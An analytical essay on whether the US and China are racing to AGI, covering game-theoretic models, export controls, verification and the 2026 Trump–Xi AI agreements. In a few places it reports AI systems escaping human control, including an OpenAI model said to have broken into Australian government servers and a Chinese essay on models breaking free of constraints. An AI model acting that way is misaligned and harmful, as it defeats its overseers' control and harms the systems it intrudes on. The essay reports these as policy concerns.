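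The argument about influence is better. In an ordinary two-by-two game, neither side's choice affects the other's, but governments watch each other for years. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race too, and it can remove part of that reason by holding back. If this effect is large enough, restraint is the better policy even with the payoffs in the first row. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, but they think no state is ever in that position.

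Supporters of racing can reply that restraint might encourage a rival to race. A laggard gains more by racing when the leader slows down, because it then has a real chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues' model includes a world in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. How China would respond to an American slowdown is an empirical question about its government's motives. A government that badly wanted AGI would see an opportunity, while one that mainly feared American domination would be reassured.

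### What Beijing is trying to do

Chinese policy documents mostly emphasise using AI. The State Council's 2017 plan did set a goal that sounds like a race, to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. But the most important recent document, the "AI+" plan of August 2025, sets targets for adoption. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Even Anthropic, which calls the Communist Party "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power, describes AI+ as a policy for integrating AI into the economy and the state. Kyle Chan described it the same way in his testimony to Congress.

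Chinese state spending also suggests that Beijing is not in a desperate hurry to build AGI. In 2024 the third round of China's national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), almost six times the 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in a national AI fund set up the following year. American companies plan to spend $500 billion on the Stargate data centres alone. That comparison is rough, since it sets private plans against state funds and leaves out spending by Chinese companies and provinces, but a government rushing to build AGI would probably have spent more.

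Beijing's treatment of chips is more revealing. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, Beijing tries to do without American chips to drive self-reliance, even though Chinese AI companies badly want them. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of having them "huge, really huge". A state that expected AGI within two years, and thought that coming second would be fatal, would take every chip it could get. Beijing is giving up some speed now for independence later, which makes sense if it expects a contest lasting decades. It could also make sense for a state that planned to race but feared that Washington would cut off its supply halfway.

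China also lets its companies give their best models away. Zhou Li (2026) notes in a Chinese commentary, *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, that Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 were all released with their full weights. Anthropic had reported in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from this practice, so it may not last. For now, these releases are hard to reconcile with a secret bid for dominance, because an American company can download the models as easily as a Chinese one.

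Chinese AI companies are more ambitious than the state. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said for years that AGI is the company's goal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a review of Chinese statements, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If that is right, they are pursuing AGI as their American competitors are, but without the Americans' expectation that it will lead to superintelligence.

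The armed forces are a partial exception to the emphasis on the economy. Anthropic writes that Chinese strategists see AI as the way to catch up with and eventually surpass the American military, and that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is a serious military programme, but an army can pursue it with models a few months old.

### The Qiushi essay on loss of control

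Chinese officials have also begun to write about the danger. On 16 November 2026 Qiushi published an essay under the name Qing Yuan, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. It states that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people don't expect, which could even threaten human survival. It adds that no country can deal with such risks alone.

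According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In the same post, jacquesthibs warns that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Qiushi's website repeated the passage word for word 11 days later in an extract for a wider audience, which is slight evidence that the editors meant it.

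The third version of China's AI safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, found that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the same risks that worried Anthropic's researchers.

But the remedies are mild. A second extract on Qiushi's website calls for red lines, early warning and emergency response, and for AI that always stays under human control. It also calls for giving industry room to experiment. It recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The essay never proposes slowing down. Zhong Yan's commentary in July had said explicitly that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer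 to loss of control.

In the RAND model's terms, the essay suggests that Beijing's estimate of c, the harm from a rushed AGI, is rising. It doesn't show that the estimate is high enough to make China give anything up. The essay also complains about export controls and accuses unnamed countries of treating AI as a national security issue, so part of its purpose is diplomatic.

Overall, the evidence favours the view that China is pursuing adoption and fast following rather than trying to reach AGI first. But most of it comes from public documents, which are the easiest evidence for a government to shape and would show little trace of a secret project. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, similarly found that neither China's rhetoric nor the public evidence on its investments supports the view that it is racing to AGI.

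A supporter of racing has a good reply, which is that China could become first without wanting to, because a follower that keeps going at full speed will overtake a leader that stops for long enough. Premise 2 is therefore true in the weak sense that China will not stop of its own accord, but unproven in the strong sense that it will race whatever America does. The weak version is a good reason for the United States not to halt alone for several years. It doesn't support a sprint, because a country doesn't need to speed up to stay ahead of a rival that is content to follow.

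### What Washington is trying to do

There is far more talk of racing in the United States than in China. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative. But the plan describes the prize as having the largest AI ecosystem, which would let America set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and AGI is at most one route to that.

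By late 2026 the language had grown bolder. On 29 September President Trump gathered the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarises the terms he offered them as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The same day he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. Days later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But by 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping, he was musing that superintelligence "may be too super" and promising "joint guardrails".

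American actions are less consistent than American slogans. Nobody has set up the Manhattan Project that the congressional commission wanted, and the Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A state that cared only about reaching AGI first would probably not blacklist one of the companies most likely to build it. Zhou Li takes the label as a sign of deep disagreement within the government over who should control AI.

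Export controls show the same division. In *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Seth (2026) describes a tougher American line in July. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote and directed November's rule on renting American chips overseas. But Washington still licenses the sale of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. The Commerce Department also reportedly stalled for months over blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

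Behind the muddle are two theories of how to compete. Anthropic and its allies think that AI which builds its own successors could soon give the leader a decisive advantage, so the United States should deny China chips now. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November but returned to the post within two weeks, expects ordinary progress, and would rather keep China dependent on American technology than push it to make its own. Rhodium Group modelled both policies. The figures show how many times as much computing power the United States would have as Chinese firms:

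| | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip industry does well | 2030, if it does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent American chips under supervision | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Strict controls make the largest difference if China's own chip industry fails. If it succeeds, they leave the United States with five times China's computing power in 2030 instead of three times, and Huang worries that the controls make that success more likely. A government should therefore prefer strict controls if it expects the decisive moment in 2027, but it has more reason to hesitate if it expects a long contest. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between strict and loose controls, which would be surprising from a state that believed its survival was at stake.

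### Whether talk of a race creates one

In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of talking about one. Such talk can discourage cooperation and careful debate even if nobody is racing, and it can also start a race. For example, if American officials announce that whoever gets AGI first will dominate the world, Chinese leaders who had thought of AI as a tool for factories might conclude that they can't risk losing. They would then invest more, and American officials would cite the investment as proof that they were right.

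Beijing's response to Amodei's essay illustrates this suspicion. The essay proposed slowing frontier AI development, but it also asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry responded with hostility. Thorbecke writes that Beijing dismissed some of the warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. A rival that can take a proposal for restraint as a hostile act is unlikely to be reassured by open talk of winning. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?* for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Anthropic's warning deserves to be taken seriously but shouldn't become cover for escalating the rivalry.

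The history of Chinese chip policy weakens the claim. Beijing created its national chip fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 strategy a year later, well before Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022. American rhetoric about AGI can't have caused a drive for self-reliance that began years earlier. More than a year after the Action Plan, Chinese policy still centres on adoption, and articles in the Party's main journal discuss governing AI rather than beating America to it, which suggests that talk alone doesn't start a race quickly.

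A state's actions probably do more than its words to make a rival race. The missile gap of the late 1950s grew out of boasts and bad intelligence, but it became an arms race when the Americans built a thousand missiles. Export controls, raids on smugglers and public discussion of bombing data centres give Beijing a stronger reason to respond than slogans do. A self-fulfilling race is a real danger, and in the table of payoffs above, even a moderate effect on the rival's choice can reverse the case for racing. This process has gone much further in Washington, where officials use a supposed Chinese race to justify an American one, than in Beijing.

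### Several races at once

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that the United States and China are running several AI races at once. Anthropic similarly describes competition on four fronts: building the most capable models, putting them to use at home, selling them to the rest of the world, and keeping society stable while the economy changes. It also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

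The two countries can lead in different areas. Bauschard imagines an America whose models solve the hardest problems in mathematics and a China that has AI in more of its factories, hospitals and schools. The question of who is ahead would then have no single answer. It is more useful to ask whether one side can do something to the other that the other can't prevent, for how long, and on what scale.

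This changes the case for racing in two ways. First, a contest over adoption or exports has no point at which one side loses for good, so it gives neither side a reason to strike first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call it a race, for the same reason that nobody talks of a GDP race. Second, a country could slow down in the most dangerous area and keep competing in the others. The United States might delay training its most powerful systems while it put existing ones to work in industry and the armed forces, which are far behind in using the technology the country already has.

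Anthropic replies that intelligence matters most, because a better model improves everything else, including the next model. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI capabilities. If AI research is about to run itself, a country that fell behind in AI capabilities might soon be behind in every race, and the several races would become one again. METR's findings at Anthropic make this possibility harder to dismiss than it was when Kahl and Mitre wrote, but so far neither government acts as if it believes this will happen.

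## What could change the incentives to race

In the one-shot RAND model, each country chooses its pace once. Real governments choose again with every budget and new AI model, so Abraham and colleagues also describe a race with many rounds. Their formula shows which changes would make restraint easier, and how much that depends on how close AGI is.

### A race with many rounds

In each round, each country chooses caution or haste. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and the game ends with the payoffs of the one-shot model. With probability p, it doesn't arrive, and each country collects an interim payoff, such as the income from that year's ordinary AI, before playing again. A country's interim payoff is C if both are cautious and F if it hurries alone.

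Suppose first that each country picks a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. The condition for restraint follows in four steps:

1. On average, p/(1 − p) rounds pass without AGI. That is nine rounds if p is 0.9.
2. If both countries are cautious, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B from AGI, plus C for each of those rounds.
3. A country that hurries alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c from AGI, plus F for each of those rounds.
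4. Caution is therefore better if ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) is less than C − F.

The second bracket is the gain from hurrying against a cautious rival in the one-shot game. With A at 100, B at 20, x at 0.3 and c at 10, it is 16 − 10, or 6. If c is 30, it is −14. The table shows how much more caution has to earn per round than hurrying alone:

| p | Average rounds without AGI | C − F needed if c = 10 | C − F needed if c = 30 |
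|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.7 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | −14 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 24 | −56 |

When AGI is far off and c is 10, a small interim benefit from caution is enough to sustain cooperation. As AGI gets closer, countries have fewer rounds in which to collect that benefit, and the prize matters more. Abraham and colleagues therefore list a high p among the conditions that favour cooperation, but the last column shows that this holds only in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, the countries are in a trust dilemma, and restraint gets easier as AGI approaches because the catastrophe both want to avoid is also closer.

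In the meantime, caution probably pays less than haste, because a developer that skips a month of testing can usually sell its model a month earlier. Accidents that drive customers away could reverse this, but for now C − F is probably negative. If it is, and if c is as low as 10, two countries that fix their pace in advance will not hold back at any value of p.

### Punishing a rival that cheats

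Countries can also react to each other. Under a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger, both start out cautious, but if either hurries even once, both hurry from then on. The country that hurries first then has better odds for only one round. If the interim payoffs are all equal, it gains 16 × (1 − p), where 16 is the value of the better odds and 1 − p is the chance that AGI arrives in that round. It loses c, because AGI will be rushed whenever it arrives. With c at 10, restraint can last as long as p is above 0.375.

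The threat of retaliation can keep states restrained even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the game is repeated. Nash made this point about the hundred rounds that Alchian and Williams played. The threat stops working when AGI is so likely to arrive in the next round that a state whose rival defects would have no time to retaliate.

Ordinary profits can also weaken the threat. Suppose hurrying earns a country 1 more per round whatever its rival does. Restraint still holds if p is 0.5 or 0.8. It fails at 0.9 because nine rounds of extra profit nearly offset the harm from a catastrophe, and at 0.2 because one round of cheating is likely to decide the race. An agreement might be easiest to keep in the middle of the race, after the danger has become large compared with a year's profits and before the race is close to ending.

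Under a grim trigger, a single false accusation also ends restraint for good. If p is 0.9 and each round brings a 5 per cent chance that one side wrongly accuses the other, restraint has a 31 per cent chance of collapsing this way before AGI arrives. With a milder punishment, restraint would survive more mistakes, but the threat would deter less.

Accurate forecasts of when AGI will arrive could also undermine cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, neither side can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Knowing this, they also defect in the round before, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. They can sustain cooperation only if they don't know which round will be the last. If both governments became sure that the next generation of models would be AGI, they would lose much of their reason to hold back now.

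### How far each term has to move

In the one-shot example, the gain from hurrying is 16 and the cost is 10. Any one of these changes would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma:

| Term | Now | Needed if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| First-mover prize, A − B | 80 | below 50 |
| Improvement in the odds from hurrying alone, 0.5 − x | 0.2 | below 0.125 |
| Cost of a rushed AGI, c | 10 | above 16 |

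If only one term changes, the cost exceeds the gain only if the prize or the improvement in the odds falls by more than 37 per cent, or the cost rises by more than 60 per cent. Smaller changes are enough if they are combined. If the prize and the improvement in the odds each fell by a fifth and the cost rose by a fifth, the gain would fall from 16 to 10.2 and the cost would rise from 10 to 12. So a measure that looks too weak on its own may still be worth having, which critics can miss when they dismiss each proposal separately.

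### Making second place less costly

Sharing the benefits of AGI narrows the prize quickly, because each unit the winner gives away lowers A and raises B. A credible promise to hand over 16 would leave the winner with 84 and the loser with 36. The gain from hurrying would then be 9.6, just under the cost of 10.

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* implies that states already in a race would have to share far more. It aims higher, too: states should wait as long as a planner who counted both countries' losses. With π as the probability that AGI is safe, I the investment and D each state's loss in a catastrophe, the follower's share has to be at least

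(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

If I is 10, π is 0.5 and D is 100, the follower must get 45 per cent. A share of 20 per cent would barely help, because it would raise the value at which states rush to deploy from 20 to only 33, while the planner would wait for 220. Tan suggests a treaty based on the "windfall clause", a promise made before anyone has AGI to distribute the extraordinary profits it brings. Because nobody knows D or π, Tan would set the share higher than the formula requires and accept some unnecessary delay.

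A promise to share the gains from AGI faces a commitment problem, because a dominant winner could stop paying. Each state could pay partly in advance, for instance by giving its rival shares in its AI companies or access to its models, but that would strengthen a competitor while the race was still on. Money is also the easiest part of the prize to divide, and annual payments won't compensate the loser if governments want AGI mainly for power over each other.

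American policy currently strengthens the incentive to race. Export controls and the crackdown on distillation make it harder for China to copy what American companies build, which lowers B and makes coming second worse. These policies may well be justified on other grounds, such as keeping cyber weapons out of hostile hands.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy would raise B. A country whose networks, economy and deterrent could survive a rival's lead would have less reason to fear that lead. If resilience raised B from 20 to 60, the gain from hurrying would fall to 8. A government could start on the policy immediately, and unlike a windfall clause, it doesn't depend on a rival keeping its word.

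However, better defences may also protect a country from its own mistakes. If the same programme cut c from 10 to 5, a country would gain 8 by hurrying and lose only 5, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Some forms of resilience, such as hiding missile launchers, avoid this problem because they protect a country from its rival's AGI but do little to contain an escaped AI at home. Stronger power grids and hospitals help against both threats, which is a good reason to build them but makes their effect on the race uncertain.

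### Making haste more expensive

A government can penalize developers for taking risks. The loss from a catastrophe cancels out of Tan's calculation, but a penalty that falls only on whoever deployed the AI does not. Tan finds that in a winner-takes-all race, the penalty must be at least 2D, where D is one state's loss from a catastrophe. The deploying state then takes into account the other state's loss as well as its own.

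Tan proposes that developers put up money in advance, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, because nobody could collect a fine after a global catastrophe. Developers would forfeit the money if they deployed an AGI without independent safety certification, whether or not anything went wrong.

That scheme requires a smaller deposit than the one in Tan's equations, where the developer pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If D is 100 and the chance of failure is 50 per cent, a penalty paid only on failure has to be 200. A forfeit that a developer is certain to pay for skipping certification would have the same effect at 100. Even that is ten times what the AGI cost to build in this example, and Tan concedes that no company or state could post the full sum to cover global ruin. The proposal is more realistic for disasters that a country would survive, such as the failure of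 a power grid.

Liability and sharing work better together. In the same example, a 30 per cent share for the follower and a conditional penalty of 70 would make states wait slightly longer than the planner would, whereas sharing alone requires a 45 per cent share and liability alone requires a penalty of 200. Tan also argues that the two work better together, because liability does not reduce the prize and a state might accept losing its deposit in exchange for dominance.

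The deposit would be harder to arrange between rival states, because it is unclear who would hold it and no court can make both Washington and Beijing pay. Each government can impose liability on its own companies, which would ease domestic competition, the source of much of the haste. But a government that believes it is in a race for survival would be tempted to waive the rules or build AGI itself.

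### Agreeing on the danger

If the danger is real and governments have underestimated it, raising c is easier than any of these measures. Research, shared tests and frank talks between scientists could all raise it, though Abraham and colleagues stress that governments must share the same assessment.

The warning also has to come before the race starts. Tan points out that the RAND model describes countries that can still decide whether to race, and that a worse catastrophe does not slow countries whose rivals are already racing.

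Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which rivals held back because they recognised a shared danger. But the Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate it, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from one of the programme's facilities at Sverdlovsk. Recognising a shared danger is evidently not enough if neither side can see what the other is doing.

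### Checking what a rival is doing

Whether inspections can persuade a country to hold back depends partly on how accurate they are. Suppose c is 20, so that each country must be 80 per cent sure of its rival's caution before it holds back, and each starts out 60 per cent sure. A favourable report from inspectors who are right 90 per cent of the time raises a country's confidence to 93 per cent. If the inspectors are right only 70 per cent of the time, its confidence rises to 78 per cent, and it still hurries. If c is 10, even perfect inspectors would make no difference to a one-shot choice.

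The speed of detection also matters in the repeated game. We can treat a round as the time a country needs to discover cheating and respond. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within a year, a country that cheats gains 0.9 on average if it goes unnoticed for a month, 8 if for a year, and 12 if for two years. With c at 10, inspections have to catch cheating within about 17 months. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within a month, they have to catch it within about six weeks.

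This supports what Tan says about verification. Tan imagines monitoring of computing hardware, independent safety audits and requirements that developers be able to interpret how their models work. While a rival is plainly far from AGI, such checks would let the leader stop worrying about it and take its time over safety. Near the end, they could instead speed up the race, because a state that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system, which Tan calls "breakout". Tan's equations contain no term for what each side knows, so the model makes this argument plausible but doesn't prove it. The repeated game gives it some support, since restraint fails at p = 0.2 even though the victim always learns of the cheating by the next round.

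Tan proposes combining verification with sharing, so that the state in second place has less reason to rush. Fudenberg and Koh find that a little more transparency can destroy restraint when trust is moderate, which is another reason not to assume inspections are harmless.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control could work for AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone", where any inspection thorough enough to trust would be too intrusive for a state to accept. Nuclear weapons need distinctive plants that serve few other purposes, so inspectors can count and watch those plants without seeing much else. But to tell military AI from civilian AI, inspectors would have to look so closely that they would learn the other side's military and commercial secrets.

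Their alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree on ways to make military systems recognisable, such as watermarks that others can verify, separate hardware or particular safety protocols, but would not try to limit AI. Companies could gain by joining, because governments might pay more for compliant products, shut non-members out of valuable markets and help with the cost of compliance.

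The cartel addresses part of the problem. A rival that could tell a data centre ran only civilian systems would have less reason to bomb it, and Jervis's security dilemma is milder when states can distinguish offensive preparations from others. The cartel also needs fairly few companies to cooperate.

But the cartel is a poor fit for AGI. A model that can do nearly all cognitive work is a military asset even if its developer trained it for civilian use, and the leading state could put it to military use after inspections ended. A watermark shows where a model came from but can't show how its owner will use it later. The cartel might ease competition over drones and targeting systems while leaving the race to AGI almost unchanged. Evidence about how much computing power each side uses, and for how long, would be more useful for the AGI race than a label saying "civilian".

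### Whether speed and openness would steady the race

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether slowing down is desirable. Kreps prefers a fast, open race because it would shorten the "pre-AGI zone" of uncertainty, though she thinks governments have ways to manage that risk. She describes AGI as "cognitive infrastructure" that, once it arrives, could help states predict each other's behaviour. Brundage expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027 and thinks this pace, combined with competition, is already the crisis. He wants baseline safety standards, verification and incentives to comply.

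Whether a slow path to AGI is better than a fast one depends heavily on the yearly risk of war. For example, one path might take ten years and have a 10 per cent chance of ending in loss of control, while another takes two years. If each year of uncertainty brings a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous war, the slow path ends well only 31 per cent of the time, and the fast path is better unless its chance of loss of control is above 61 per cent. If the yearly risk of war is 2 per cent, the slow path ends well 74 per cent of the time, and that threshold falls to 23 per cent.

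The record of relations between nuclear powers seems closer to two per cent a year, which favours Brundage. Kreps's case would be stronger if uncertainty about AGI proved far more dangerous than past uncertainty about missiles. She also recommends both speed and openness, which need not go together. Openness might calm a slow race as much as a fast one, and competition tends to make developers both quicker and more secretive. The collection's editors also ask whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. A fast race in which each side hides its best models would have the dangers that both Brundage and Kreps fear.

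### Making an attack less attractive

Some measures are meant to keep the race from leading to war without stopping it. Mazarr proposes combining restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening sabotage. Restraint means not seeking the kind of dominance a rival would find intolerable, and assurance means trying to convince the rival of this restraint. Resilience makes an attack, or a temporary lead, less decisive.

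In the rough test for a preventive strike, restraint and assurance lower the loss an attacker hopes to avoid, and resilience lowers the strike's chance of success. Suppose a state would suffer a loss of 100 if it lost the race, a strike would cut the rival's chance of winning by 0.2, and the expected harm to the state from striking is 9. If assurance lowered the loss to 70 and resilience meant that a strike would cut the rival's chance by only 0.12, the benefit of striking would fall from 20 to 8.4, which is less than the expected harm, so the state would hold back.

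Assurance is the weakest of the three. American presidents serve at most eight years, Chinese leaders answer to no voters, and neither can bind whoever controls an AGI in 2035. Promises of peace are also hard to reconcile with a policy of staying ahead by any means. But resilience gives a state some protection if the assurances prove false, so Mazarr's plan is less fragile than one that depends on trust alone. Unlike MAIM, it also doesn't require AI projects to remain exposed to sabotage.

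More narrowly, states could promise not to attack each other's data centres. India and Pakistan have a similar agreement about nuclear installations and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, despite repeated fighting. Neither side would have to reveal what it is training. The agreement would be weakest against covert cyberattacks, because the victim may not know that anyone has broken the promise. Supporters of MAIM would also object that it gives up the threat meant to prevent a bid for dominance.

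### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI more in 2026 than in any earlier year. Presidents Trump and Xi met in May, September and November, and most of the results on AI came from the last two meetings.

Officials prepared the September summit over the preceding weekend, in talks that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). The two countries had also just held their first AI dialogue under Trump. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes it as their first AI dialogue, but American and Chinese officials had already discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024.

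At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). According to the Chinese account of the talks, the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

The White House published its list of results late the next night. Two were substantive, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*: a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet next by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Nobody said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk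 after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to continue.

Before the November meeting, Bessent said the US and China would use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI and set up a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for better coordination on safety risks and for AI that always stays under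 human control, but it mentions no pledge about military operations. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The new pledge resembles one that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It covers more kinds of force, but "major" and "involved" are vague terms, and an officer who approves a target list in ten seconds would count as involved.

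None of the published results limits how fast either country develops AI, how much computing power it uses or what it may train. AsiaOne reports Bessent's view that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents overseas. In the RAND model's terms, Washington was trying to improve its odds of winning and lower B while discussing c.

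The results don't mention attacks on AI projects either. The human-control pledge would stop a machine from starting a major operation on its own, but a government would order most of the attacks that strategists worry about. A president who decided to bomb a data centre, or to have many AI agents hack it, would meet the requirement for human involvement.

The incident channel could help keep an accident from leading to war. In RAND's exercise about attacks on Los Angeles, players wanted to prepare for war if they blamed China, but wanted China's help if they blamed an escaped AI. A direct line could let Beijing say that an attack was an accident, and perhaps prove it by sharing technical details. If an American model breaks into Chinese government servers, as OpenAI's did into Australian ones, Washington will need to explain itself within hours. Beijing may not believe the explanation, because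 a state that had attacked deliberately would say the same thing.

Shared testing methods could help in a different way, because two governments that run the same tests and see the same alarming results are more likely to agree on the danger, which Abraham and colleagues consider necessary. This falls well short of verified restraint, but it requires neither side to reveal its models' weights or slow down, so it is about as much as the two governments are likely to accept now. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreeing which incidents the channel is for would be a modest next step.
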